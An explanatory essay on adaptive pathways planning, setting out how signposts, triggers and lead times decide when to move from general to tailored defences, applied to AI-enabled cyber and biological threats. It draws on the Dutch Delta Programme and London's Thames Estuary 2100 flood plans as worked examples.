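# Adaptive pathways and trigger points in AI preparedness: when to move from general to specific defences

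## The choice between general and specific defences

Adaptive pathways planning is a method for deciding when to take expensive protective measures against a danger whose eventual size is unknown. Planners start with steps that would help in many possible futures. They watch a few indicators and agree in advance which stronger measure will follow if an indicator reaches a set value. Flood authorities in the Netherlands and London have used the method to plan defences that can take 20 or 30 years to put in place, without a confident forecast of the sea level in 2100.

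People preparing for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. An AI model might help criminals break into hospital networks or help someone make a pathogen. Governments and companies can prepare broadly or for one specific threat, but they cannot afford a separate defence against every threat they can imagine.

### Generic and tailored defences

A general defence helps against many threats. In cybersecurity, one example is tested backups. A hospital that keeps copies of its records and has practised restoring them can recover from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), but also from a fire or an employee's mistake. Disease surveillance is an example from biology. Laboratories that routinely test patients and wastewater can detect both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

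A tailored defence is a measure designed against one identified threat. If a particular AI model can find certain flaws in widely used software, patching those flaws is a tailored defence. In biology, an example is a vaccine against one pathogen, together with the factory capacity to make it.

If the feared attack never comes, the hospital will still have paid for backup storage and drills every year, but these will have helped whenever a server failed, and the surveillance network will still have tracked influenza. Planners therefore call such measures low-regret. A stockpiled vaccine against a pathogen that nobody releases is almost entirely wasted. The doses expire, the production line stands idle, and its developers could have spent those years on another disease. Patching falls in between. It takes up engineers' time and requires some systems to go offline, but it also fixes flaws that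 human attackers might have found anyway.

If an attack does come, general defences may not address the harm it causes. Backups don't help when patient records are stolen, and surveillance can detect an outbreak but can't cure anyone. There is a good case for buying general defences early and having the specific defence ready when the attack comes, but planners still have to decide when to start paying for the specific one.

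### Planning without a forecast

The traditional approach, which some planners call "predict-and-act", is to forecast the threat and buy the defence that suits the forecast. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2015) objects that a plan tuned to the most likely future can deteriorate quickly if events deviate slightly from it. Adding a handful of scenarios is of limited help, since they still miss most of what could happen. He wants analysts to ask which actions today are likely to serve best, given that they cannot predict the future.

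His argument concerns deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for calculating them. Walker's definition also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes. A roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone accepts the odds. AI seems to qualify as deeply uncertain. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) describes OECD scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau in AI progress to acceleration. The OECD attached no probabilities to them and found too little evidence to rule any of them out.

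Walker lists four ways to plan under such conditions: prepare for the worst case, which is costly and may still fail against a surprise; accept some damage and concentrate on recovering quickly; choose a fixed plan that does tolerably well across the widest range of futures; or plan from the start to change course as conditions change. Generic defences fit the second and third approaches fairly well, while tailoring a defence to every imaginable threat would be the most expensive form of worst-case planning. The fourth approach, adaptive planning, lets a government hold generic defences now and add a tailored one later, provided it has a way to tell when to do so.

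A signpost is an indicator that planners monitor to see whether a plan still fits events. A trigger is the value of the signpost at which an action agreed in advance must start. Both make sense only in relation to an adaptation tipping point, the condition under which a measure no longer meets its objective.

Technicians at an imaginary hospital need ten days to install a security update, and they aim to finish before attackers exploit the flaw. A useful signpost would be the usual time between a flaw's announcement and the first attack that uses it. The tipping point comes when that time falls to ten days, because the technicians can then no longer count on finishing before the first attack. A sensible trigger for starting work on a stronger defence would come earlier, when the time falls to perhaps 30 days.

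### Warning time and lead time

The longer the stronger measure takes to put in place, the further ahead of the tipping point the trigger should lie. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, define a measure's lead time as the time needed to study, prepare and carry it out. For a trigger, lead time must also include the time people may take to notice that the signpost has crossed it and to agree to act. It therefore runs from the crossing of the trigger to the day the new defence works. Warning time runs from the same crossing to the moment when the threat outgrows the defences in place.

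A trigger works only if

warning time ≥ lead time.

Haasnoot and colleagues derive the same condition by working backwards from the tipping point. They subtract the lead time to get the latest date on which a decision can still produce a defence in time. The signal has to arrive before that date.

Suppose a threat will outgrow the existing defences six months after the signpost crosses the trigger, and a tailored defence takes 12 months: one to notice the crossing, two to decide and nine to build. Even if everyone follows the plan, the population will be exposed for six months. If officials noticed and decided on the first day, it would still be exposed for three months, because construction alone takes nine.

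Planners can close the gap by choosing a lower trigger value, one that the signpost reaches at least six months sooner. They can also do part of the work beforehand. Walker suggests completing studies, engineering designs and financial plans in advance and keeping them ready. This would leave just enough time after the trigger if it shortened the remaining work by six months. A third option is to strengthen the generic defences so that the tipping point arrives later. If planners can do none of this, the trigger is no longer useful, and they have to build the defence now or accept the gap.

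Lowering the trigger leads to more false alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues want a signal to be both timely and reliable, but improving one tends to weaken the other. A false signal leads to misplaced spending, and a missed signal means the defence comes too late. The choice of signpost involves a similar trade-off. Sea level, which is closer to the cause, tends to give an earlier and clearer signal than flood damage, but flood damage is more persuasive to ministers.

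They deal with this by matching the strength of the evidence to the cost of the action. They measure strength with a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing a trend this strong if nothing were really changing. They call a signal strong if the p-value is below 5 percent, moderate from 5 to 15 percent, and weak from 15 to 25 percent. A weak signal is enough to start research and preparation, while a large investment normally requires a strong one. But if a flood defence takes decades to complete and finishing late would be disastrous, they accept acting on a weak signal, and in some cases deciding before there is any signal.

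### From army planning to adaptive policy

Much of this thinking began in military planning. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US Army could no longer plan for one likely world. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the authors developed for the Army at RAND, an American research institute. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan rests and ask which of them could fail within the planning period. They define signposts that would show an assumption weakening. Then they choose shaping actions, meant to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. The paper's example of a hedge is moving the barbecue under the eaves before a picnic, which leaves less to do if it rains.

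The method includes a test for whether an action can wait. The planner can wait if a warning that the assumption is failing is likely to come early enough to complete the action. If the warning is likely to come too late, Dewar and colleagues advise considering the action now. If there will be no warning, waiting is still safe when the action would be quick enough to help even after the assumption has plainly failed. Some defences are therefore fast enough to deploy without an early trigger, as long as the organisation can bear the damage in the meantime.

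One might object that adaptive planning appeals to people who do not trust predictions of the threat, yet this test requires them to predict its speed, which experts are likely to disagree about. Dewar and colleagues partly answer this by asking for the earliest date at which the assumption could plausibly fail, rather than the most likely date. For lead time, though, they ask how long the action would "nominally" take. A cautious planner would surely compare the shortest plausible warning with the longest plausible lead time.

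In their military examples, the amount of warning varies widely. An opponent developing a counter to American long-range weapons has to demonstrate the technology and then field it, and the time between the two gives the Army an approximate schedule. But anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the Arab–Israeli War of 1973, and the authors treat that surprise as a reason to start some hedges at once.

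They also retell a case from the oil company Shell, where planners had imagined a world in which firms traded oil like any other commodity. Designing a trading system generally takes years. Shell began early because the scenario was plausible, and had the system running by the time the oil price collapsed. This is a success story from a book on strategic planning, so it illustrates why lead time matters but is weaker evidence that the method works in general. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, and that following one plan over the years proves little without a rival plan to compare it with. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful.

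The approach moved into civilian policy with RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), a study for three Dutch ministries that had to plan airports in a fast-changing market. Its process separates actions to take now from actions that can wait for more information, and pairs signposts with triggers for contingency plans. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) then made the general case in an operations research journal. They argued that no fixed policy is likely to do well in every plausible future, so policymakers should prefer a policy that is robust across many futures to one that is optimal for a best estimate. They also expected that new information would probably resolve the uncertainties over time. A trigger requires the stronger assumption that the information will arrive at least one lead time before the harm. By 2012 water researchers were also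 working with pathways, which are sequences of measures in which the next one takes over before the present one fails. In 2013 Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues combined pathways with adaptive policymaking in a single method.

### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest counterpart in writing on AI. Bernardi and colleagues observe that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI try to control which systems developers build and who gets access to them, which they expect to become harder. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another firm claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Users can also remove or circumvent a model's safeguards, and restrictions on dangerous uses tend to block good ones too. Bernardi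 and colleagues therefore urge governments to also reduce the harm that follows once a capability has spread.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptive measures by where they break a chain that runs from the development of a capability through its spread and harmful use to an initial harm and then a wider impact. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear phishing messages, fraudulent e-mails aimed at particular employees. The company can *avoid* the attack by making staff names and contact details hard to obtain. It can *defend* by training staff to recognise such messages and by limiting who can open sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, the company can *remedy* the damage, for instance by having kept false documents on its servers so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen files.

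A measure's place in this classification does not determine whether it is generic or tailored. Backup power for hospitals, one of the paper's remedies for attacks on infrastructure, is generic because it helps in any blackout. Using AI to find and patch software flaws could be either, depending on whether engineers are cleaning up their code in general or trying to fix flaws before one known model can exploit them.

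Bernardi and colleagues propose a repeating cycle in which society assesses the risks, assesses possible responses, then carries some of them out and measures the effect. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. They recognise that AI may raise challenges faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent even if the lapse is brief. One of their recommendations is staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model, which would in effect lengthen the warning time. However, the framework includes no way to tell whether the cycle runs fast enough. If one cycle takes 12 months and society has only 6 months to respond to the threat, it fails as in the earlier example, however well it performs each step.

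Some AI developers have made if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards if a model shows a stated capability. Xavier proposes something similar for public institutions. They would monitor what AI systems can do and set triggers in advance, and crossing one would automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. They would also review the whole arrangement at set intervals, such as every three or six months. An institution that checked its signposts only at a half-yearly review could learn of a crossing almost six months late, which would use up nearly all the warning time in the example above before anyone had made a decision.

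Xavier says that nobody has yet tested the proposal empirically. It also covers only part of the method, omitting lead times for the controls, tipping points for the measures already in place, and a map of which measure should follow which. Fuller plans for AI may exist elsewhere, but an institution that adopted this one would still have to work out how many months pass between an alarm and a working control.

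## How the Dutch Delta Programme builds a pathways plan

The sea or the large rivers could flood about two-thirds of the Netherlands, and in dry summers large parts of the country draw fresh water from two linked lakes, the IJsselmeer and the Markermeer. The Delta Programme is the national plan for dealing with floods and water shortages. It grew out of a commission that the government set up in 2007 to find ways to prevent future disasters. Wim Kuijken, the programme's first head, said in 2010 that uncertainty about the climate, the population and the economy called for a new way of planning. He wanted to keep options open and avoid lock-in, where one decision rules out good choices later.

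Dutch planners also complained that when new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, they had to update every strategy that relied on the old ones. A plan based on tipping points needs less revision when scenarios change. If a dike meets its standard until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, a new climate forecast changes the date when the dike is expected to fall short, but not the 50-centimetre limit.

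In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned these ideas into a ten-step method and tried it on the IJsselmeer. They simplified the case heavily and present it as an illustration and a tentative first test. The Delta Programme still included it in its guide to "adaptive delta management", so the case shows fairly well what Dutch planners were trying to do.

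### From objectives to sell-by dates

Planners begin by defining success, because they need a stated objective to judge whether a measure has failed. For the IJsselmeer, success meant no floods and enough fresh water for the next 100 years, with shortages no more frequent than the present rate of about once in ten years. European environmental law also required that the plan not harm nature.

Planners next describe futures in which the present system might fall short. Haasnoot and colleagues used four Dutch scenarios, which combine two climates with two versions of society. In the milder climate, the temperature rises by 1°C and summers become slightly wetter. In the harsher one, it rises by 2°C by 2100 and summer precipitation decreases by 19 percent. Across the scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the population, then 16 million, either falls to 12 million or grows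 to 24 million.

Comparing these futures with the objectives showed that the country would depend even more on the lake in droughts. The country could respond by storing more water or using less. The paper lists ten ways to do this and estimates how long each would be good enough. A measure's *sell-by date* is the date on which it reaches its tipping point.

| Fresh-water measure | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
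|---|---|---|
| Improve the present system with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake during droughts | 2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing structures | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Manage regional water more efficiently | 2050–2070 | + |
| Let the lake fall to −0.6 m in dry periods, with existing structures | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt regional structures | 2070–2090 | + |
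| Let the lake fall to −0.8 m in dry periods and adapt structures | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt regional structures | after 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ |
| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | after 2100 | + |

Several of the dates are ranges because a measure stops being adequate sooner if conditions change faster. For example, a drainage sluice might work until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. It would reach that tipping point after about 35 years if the sea rose steadily by 85 centimetres a century, and after about 86 years at 35 centimetres a century. If a replacement takes 20 years, the government would have to commit to it after about 15 years in the first case and about 66 in the second.

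The dates in the table are rough estimates. The researchers had no model of the lower Rhine fast enough to run many futures, so they combined expert judgement with earlier studies and preliminary model results, and assumed that the climate and society would change at a steady rate. They argue that a sell-by date only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Rough dates are reasonable for mapping the options but riskier for deciding when to start building. Where planners have many simulated futures, the method uses the median or quartile date for each measure, and a measure fails before its median date in about half of those futures. For a disaster defence that is slow to build, Dewar and colleagues' rule of using the earliest plausible date is safer.

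The dates also depend on the target. The researchers first estimated that existing policy would be sufficient for about 30 years. Newer model results showed that the pathways were meeting a much stricter target than intended, a shortage only once in 100 years. With the intended target of once in ten years, existing policy would last about 50 years.

### The pathways map and lock-in

A pathways map looks like a metro map. Time runs from left to right, and each measure is a coloured line that ends in a terminal station at its tipping point. Planners can switch to a longer-lasting measure at a transfer station before the terminal. Every complete route meets the minimum standard for the whole period, but the routes differ in cost and side effects, and planners compare these on a separate scorecard. The IJsselmeer map has a separate time axis for each of two scenarios, so the same terminal has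 a different date on each axis.

The paper introduces the map with an invented example in which existing policy fails after four years. Measures A and D would last the century, while measure B would need a successor after about five years. Measure C would also last the century except in one scenario, and planners could still switch to another measure if that scenario occurred. Choosing C is risky, but the risk is tolerable if someone is watching for that scenario and the switch can be completed in time.

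Some pathways on the real map block others. The IJsselmeer lies behind the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam, and its surplus water drains through sluices into the Wadden Sea when the sea is lower than the lake. This gradually stops working as the sea rises. The government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes around it, or keep the lake at its present level and install very large pumps. Raising the lake would also store water for droughts. Choosing the pumps and a fixed level for flood protection would rule out every fresh-water measure that relies on a higher lake, including the cheap rise to +0.1 metres.

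Raising the lake would deepen shallow water that birds and fish need, which could conflict with European law, and in some years the river would not bring enough water in spring to fill it. Sending more of the Rhine towards the lake in droughts would leave less water to hold back salt in the west, making a water intake at Gouda less reliable. Regions that each planned their own defences would find it hard to see such conflicts.

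The researchers also removed sequences that made little sense. They saw no point in starting with one of the largest measures, which might prove unnecessary and would still be available later. Once the government had paid to change the lake level substantially, it would have little reason to ask farmers to change their crops too.

The choice at the dam between pumping and raising the lake was less stark in practice than in the paper. According to PortNews' *Netherlands completes 32-km Afsluitdijk upgrade, boosts discharge capacity 45%* (2026), the infrastructure minister opened new sluices and a pumping station there on 1 October 2026. The six pumps can move 275 cubic metres of water a second, but operators will still let water drain by gravity whenever the sea is low enough. The programme's latest review also calls for the lake to hold more water for dry summers, so the pumps do not seem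 to have locked the country out of raising the lake. Lock-in may depend more on the size of an investment, and on whether its designers leave room for the alternative, than a simple pathways map suggests.

PortNews also reports that the dam will need more discharge capacity from around 2045. If that expansion took 20 years from decision to opening, the government would already be late in starting it.

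### Choosing early measures and signposts

People will disagree about which route on the map to take. Haasnoot and colleagues drew preferred routes for three imaginary types of decision-maker. One trusts the government to control the water and prefers managing lake levels. Another puts nature and fairness first and prefers adapting farming to the land. The third trusts markets and technology, and so prefers efficient water use and new crops. Their routes overlap at the beginning. All three could accept more efficient water use in the regions, which makes it a good early measure though they would disagree about what should follow.

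The resulting plan groups its measures by when someone has to act. Flexible lake levels and better regional water management start immediately. A much higher lake would not be necessary before 2080, but the government has to protect the option now, for instance with planning rules that stop people from building in the way. It could also pay for research into hardy crops. When a sluice needs replacing anyway, engineers can design the new one to cope with a different lake level.

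Small early steps like these shorten the lead time of the large measure, and most of them would be useful whichever route the country took. If the lake never needed to rise, the main loss would be the inconvenience of the planning rules.

Planners then attach signposts and triggers to the later measures. The paper suggests tracking natural changes such as sea level, human changes such as water use upstream, and changes in what people want, such as how much flood risk they will accept. For water demand, it suggests tracking the area of farmland and the crops grown, which change slowly and which officials can measure well. Once the early measures are in place, planners start the later ones only when a trigger is reached.

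The researchers name things to watch, but they set no value at which any particular measure must begin and don't estimate how many years each measure would take. They leave further signposts for the government to settle with the water boards (regional water authorities) and farmers. Someone deciding when to stop relying on general measures would need those missing numbers more than anything else in the plan.

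### Who watches, and how often the plan changes

The Delta Programme took its main decisions in 2014 and has assigned specific people to follow them up. A government commissioner oversees the programme. Rijksoverheid's *Benoeming deltacommissaris* (2023), a Dutch government announcement, describes the commissioner as independent and responsible for monitoring progress and advising the cabinet, even when the cabinet has not asked for advice. The commissioner reports each September, on the day the government presents its budget. The programme also has a Signal Group, which looks for developments that might require a change of strategy, and a research programme on sea level rise (Delta Programme, 2024).

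The Delta Programme reviews its main decisions and regional strategies every six years to check whether it is on schedule and whether it should change course, according to its page *The approach*. Results of the first review appeared in the 2021 programme, and those of the second in the 2027 programme, published in September 2026. A fixed review guards against a weakness of triggers, which can only detect what somebody thought to measure. Like Xavier's half-yearly checks, it can also delay a response, in this case by up to six years if nobody acts on the annual reports. Planners can probably absorb that delay for a barrier with a lead time of 30 years, but it would use up more than half the lead time of a measure that takes ten.

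Commissioner Co Verdaas presented the second review on 7 September 2026, about three years after it began in mid-2023. According to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, a statement by a water board in North Holland, the review sorts earlier choices into those that still hold, those that officials can improve, those they need to adjust, and those for which they should prepare an alternative. This is close to asking how near each measure is to its terminal on the map. The review drew on new research, recent developments and experience of carrying out the measures, which is a broader and looser basis for change than one indicator crossing an agreed value.

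DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports the review's conclusion that spending on flood defence, fresh water and adaptation to extreme weather should rise from about 1 percent of national income, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 percent. The review also recommends new pumps at IJmuiden, where a pumping station protects about 4 million people and Schiphol airport. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* puts the cost of modernising that site at €1.4 billion to €2.3 billion. Verdaas also said that technology alone would not be enough. Some farmers may have to change their crops as salt water moves inland, and households should expect flooded cellars more often.

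The review's most interesting recommendation on timing is to start preparing now to replace the Maeslant barrier, the storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, while it still works. The pathways method is meant to prompt this kind of early preparation. If the whole process took 20 to 30 years, a replacement that officials began preparing in 2026 would open between 2046 and 2056. Whether that is early enough depends on how long the present barrier can keep meeting its standard, which depends on how fast the sea rises.

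The cabinet is now applying similar reasoning outside water management. Rijksoverheid's *Volgende stap om Nederland weerbaar te houden bij klimaatverandering* (2026) summarises the cabinet's draft climate adaptation strategy, which lists options up to 2100 for housing, farming and nature as well as water. The speed of climate change is supposed to determine which choices come up and when.

### Detecting a signal in time

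The high river levels that people fear are too rare to be much use as a trigger for building stronger dikes. Some Dutch dikes have to withstand a water level with a probability of 1 in 1,250 a year. The chance of seeing such a level at least once in 30 years of records is only 2.4 percent. If climate change doubled the annual probability, that chance would rise to 4.7 percent. In either case, an official would most likely see no such event and would learn very little about whether the danger had doubled.

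More frequent extremes pose a milder form of the same problem. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that a river's yearly peak flow varies so much naturally, and records are so short, that a climate trend is very difficult to find. Sea level, land use and population change more gradually and are easier to follow. The best signpost may differ from the plan's objective, as in the 2018 monitoring study's comparison of sea level with flood damage. For example, a government that promises its citizens protection from floods may do best to base its decisions on tide gauge readings.

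The tide gauge has a weakness too. It measures how far the sea has risen, whereas planners need to know how many years remain:

warning time = remaining rise before the tipping point ÷ rate of rise.

Suppose a barrier no longer meets its standard after 30 centimetres of sea level rise, and its trigger is set at 20 centimetres. If the sea rises by 3.5 millimetres a year, the last 10 centimetres take almost 29 years. At 8.5 millimetres a year they take about 12, and if that rate doubled to 17 millimetres, they would take about 6. Even if the gauge worked perfectly, a replacement with a lead time of 20 years would be ready in time only in the slowest case.

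Faster loss of ice from Antarctica could cause an acceleration of this kind. *Adaptation to uncertain sea-level rise* (Haasnoot, Kwadijk and colleagues, 2020) explored how this would affect the Dutch plan in the second half of this century. Storm surge barriers would have to close more and more often until they stayed shut, and new investments would have much shorter useful lives. The country would have to adapt more often or in larger steps, without knowing how far the sea would eventually rise. Monitoring the ice sheet as well as the Dutch coast would give earlier warning. A trigger could also combine the height of the sea with its rate of rise, so that the same 20 centimetres would lead to faster action when the rise was accelerating.

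### Objections from practice

A trigger requires an agreed target, and politicians often prefer to keep targets vague. Haasnoot and colleagues ran into this problem. Their answer is to calculate what different targets would imply and show decision-makers the results. The shift from 30 to 50 years in their example shows how useful this could be, but also why it may cause conflict, since anyone who wants to postpone an expensive measure can ask for a looser standard instead of disputing the science.

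The map's three imaginary decision-makers agree on the first step but differ on later ones, so a trigger could show that the present measure is running out while they still disagree about what should replace it. Settling that disagreement takes time, which counts towards the lead time. The researchers reply that people can support the same measure for different reasons. Some may want to give a river more room because it lowers the risk of floods, and others because it is good for wildlife. Where no such measure exists, planners would need to settle the choice before the trigger or allow several years to settle it afterwards.

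The maps also become harder to use as a plan grows. They work best with one main objective, and the IJsselmeer example could handle two objectives only because it had just two flood measures. The Delta Programme covers many regions whose choices affect one another. The researchers suggest showing senior decision-makers a simplified map of the preferred routes, with the full version as background. This may make meetings easier, but it could also hide the interactions between regions that the full map is meant to show.

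A more political objection is that flexibility can become a reason to delay decisions. The paper presents the method as a way to find out how long a decision can wait if political conditions are unfavourable. That helps an honest planner, but it equally helps a minister who wants to leave the expense to a successor. However, the method also separates decisions that can wait from preparations that cannot, and it sets a date by which the waiting must end, so a minister who ignores the date does so openly.

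Evidence from the Delta Programme suggests that delay is a danger even after officials have decided to act. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (2026) examined freshwater measures from the programme's first phase, from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three-quarters fell behind schedule, and those on the main water system were three years late on average. Late measures almost always exceeded their original budgets. The court criticises the infrastructure minister for giving too little direction. It does not blame adaptive planning, and a conventional plan might have run just as late. But these delays arose after the measures had been chosen, with no trigger to wait for, so a planner who uses official schedules as lead times will probably set the triggers too late.

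Funding is another source of delay. Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro* reports that the Delta Fund, the national fund for large water projects, needs about €40 billion up to 2050 and has €28 billion. About 1,400 kilometres of dikes need strengthening in that period, and the province of South Holland warns that the shortfall could hold up the work. The Delta Programme's 2025 edition had already reported that the commissioner thought the fund was too small, mainly because more dikes needed upgrading than planners had expected. An agreed trigger is of limited use if the country starts looking for money only after the sea level has passed it.

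Haasnoot and colleagues predicted that a dry year would make the public more willing to support expensive water measures, and advised having plans ready for when that happened. Verdaas delivered his review after the hottest Dutch summer on record, which brought a seven-week national water shortage, and he cited that summer's extremes in making his case. One dry summer is weak evidence of a trend, but it was probably a much stronger prompt for political action than another few millimetres on a tide gauge. However, planners who depend on such a year for funding can't predict when the funding will come.

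## Thames Estuary 2100 and its decision dates

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, has the threshold values and lead times that the IJsselmeer study left out. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, drew it up with local partners, and the government approved it in 2012. The plan covers the tidal Thames, from Teddington in west London to the North Sea, until the end of the century. The Agency has since changed several of the plan's dates, in one case by 15 years.

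### The defences and their thresholds

The main danger is a storm tide, which occurs when a surge from a North Sea storm coincides with a high tide. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and more than 400 smaller structures such as pumps.

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river at Woolwich, divides the system in two. Upstream, the walls are high enough for ordinary high tides, and the Agency closes the Barrier when it expects a tide to come over them. Downstream, the walls are taller because they have to hold back storm tides on their own.

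The plan sets how high the walls must be at each stage but allows the deadlines to change. Climate London's fact sheet on the plan, *An adaptation pathway in action*, gives the thresholds as water levels relative to Ordnance Datum, the national reference point for heights.

| Threshold | Work to finish before it | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 5.24 m at Southend | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 2040 | 2040 |
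| Barrier closures average 50 a year | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m | 2065 | 2050 |
| Water level with a 0.1% yearly chance exceeds 6.5 m at the Barrier | Upgrade or replace the Barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Barrier closures average 50 a year again | Raise upstream defences by another 0.5 m | 2100 | 2090 |

These thresholds are tipping points, so the triggers have to come years before them.

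The Barrier protects central London against a storm tide with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year. As the sea rises, the tide with that probability gets higher, and once it exceeds 6.5 metres at Woolwich the Barrier no longer meets its standard. The yearly chance of a tide too high for the Barrier would then be above 1 in 1,000, though London would not flood that day. The Agency estimates the level from past tides and the expected rise in the sea, so it does not have to wait for such a tide to know that the threshold has been passed. The equivalent threshold for the downstream walls is 5.24 metres at Southend.

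The limit of 50 closures addresses the risk that the gates may not shut, even if they are tall enough. Each closure takes time away from maintenance, and the Agency thinks it could not keep the Barrier reliable if closures averaged more than 50 a year. Frequent closures also hold up ships and harm water quality upstream.

Raising the upstream walls lets the Agency allow higher tides up the river and close the Barrier less often. As the sea continues to rise, closures climb back towards 50 and the walls have to be raised another half metre. The Agency thinks raising them a third time would change the riverside too much.

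The Agency also has cheaper ways to limit the number of Barrier closures. It sometimes closes the Barrier as a precaution because it is unsure how high a tide will be, and better forecasts would avoid some of these closures. Its projections assume that by 2040 every forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres, which it already achieves for almost all high tides. The Agency also closes the Barrier when the river is high, to reduce flooding in west London. It plans to stop these closures for smaller river floods by 2035, which will leave some west London districts needing other protection.

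### Options for the end of the century

The 2012 plan had four types of option for the period after about 2070. The Agency could improve the existing Barrier, set aside four areas of marsh to hold flood water and improve the Barrier later, build a new barrier downstream, or build one with locks. There are now seven options, counting each possible site separately.

The options suit different amounts of sea level rise. An upgraded Barrier or a new one with a single set of gates would stay open on normal tides. A barrier with locks and a second set of gates could also close on many ordinary high tides, because boats could still pass and one set of gates could operate while engineers repaired the other. This design would cost more and do more harm to the environment, and the Agency says that current projections do not justify building it by 2070. But the Agency expects to need a barrier of this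 kind by 2120, whichever option it picks first. Much later, it might have to close the river permanently with a barrage.

Flood storage would extend the life of the existing Barrier by lowering the peak of a storm tide, but it would require more reliable forecasts than the Agency has today. The operators can gain a smaller amount of height by rotating the present gates slightly further than normal, which would help while they carried out improvements.

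Under the plan, the Agency will maintain most defences in some thinly populated marshes of the outer estuary at their present height and accept more frequent flooding. People there will have to rely on generic measures such as emergency plans and buildings that recover quickly from a flood.

### Working back to a decision date

As in the Dutch examples, planners find the decision date by subtracting the lead time from the projected crossing date. If the sea rises steadily, they can also convert the decision date into a sea level to watch for.

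Imagine a wall that meets its standard until the sea is 40 centimetres higher than today. If the sea rises steadily by 5 millimetres a year, that will take 80 years. If a replacement takes 30 years, the authority has to decide within 50 years, by which time the sea will have risen by 25 centimetres. It can therefore use 25 centimetres as its trigger. In general,

trigger level = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time).

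If the authority checks the gauge only every five years, the sea could rise by almost another 2.5 centimetres before anyone noticed, so a trigger of 22.5 centimetres would be safer.

If the sea rose by 10 millimetres a year instead, the trigger would fall to 10 centimetres, or 5 with the allowance for late checks, so someone has to recalculate it whenever the rate changes. An error in the lead time matters just as much, because if the replacement actually takes 40 years, it will arrive ten years late at either rate.

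The Environment Agency expects the threshold for the Thames Barrier to be crossed in about 2070. Its 2012 plan set 2050 as the deadline for choosing an option, which left 20 years. In 2023 the Agency moved the deadline to 2040, though the expected crossing date had not changed. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the earlier deadline leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction, which means the 2012 plan had allowed too little.

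The history of the present Barrier suggests that 30 years is realistic. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the catastrophic flood of 1953 led to pressure for a barrier, officials chose the site in the late 1960s, and work began in 1974. The Barrier was working by 1982, 29 years after the flood, and construction took only about eight of those years.

The 2040 choice also needs preparation. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets 2025 as the date for an investment strategy and a roadmap to the decision. By 2030 the Agency is to review the seven options, discard any that no longer work and agree a plan for acquiring land. It wants the land ready for 2050, which would leave 20 years to finish a new barrier.

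### What the reviews changed

The Agency checks ten indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten years. It tracks sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences and the operation of the Barrier. It also tracks people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk. Only a few indicators have a threshold. The others help the Agency decide, for example, whether a district has gained enough homes to justify better protection.

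The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the ten-year monitoring review, found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 15 centimetres relative to the land between 1911 and 2018. It rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole period, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The area's population had grown from 1.25 million in 2009 to 1.42 million, and the value of its homes had risen from £200 billion to £321 billion.

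The Agency also adopted the highest sea level scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The observed rate had so far been comparable with that scenario, but the scenario assumes a large acceleration. The sea had risen about 10 centimetres by 2018, so the remaining 105 centimetres would require an average of nearly 13 millimetres a year. Using a high scenario is close to Dewar and colleagues' rule that planners should prepare for the earliest plausible failure, but London may pay for some walls earlier than necessary.

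New estimates of past tides also changed the baselines from which the Agency measures future rise. The review concluded that the baseline should be higher for ordinary spring tides and lower for storm tides. Taken alone, the new baselines and projections pointed to an earlier deadline upstream and perhaps a later one downstream, with little effect on the 2070 date. A better analysis of old records can therefore move a deadline, even if the sea has behaved as expected.

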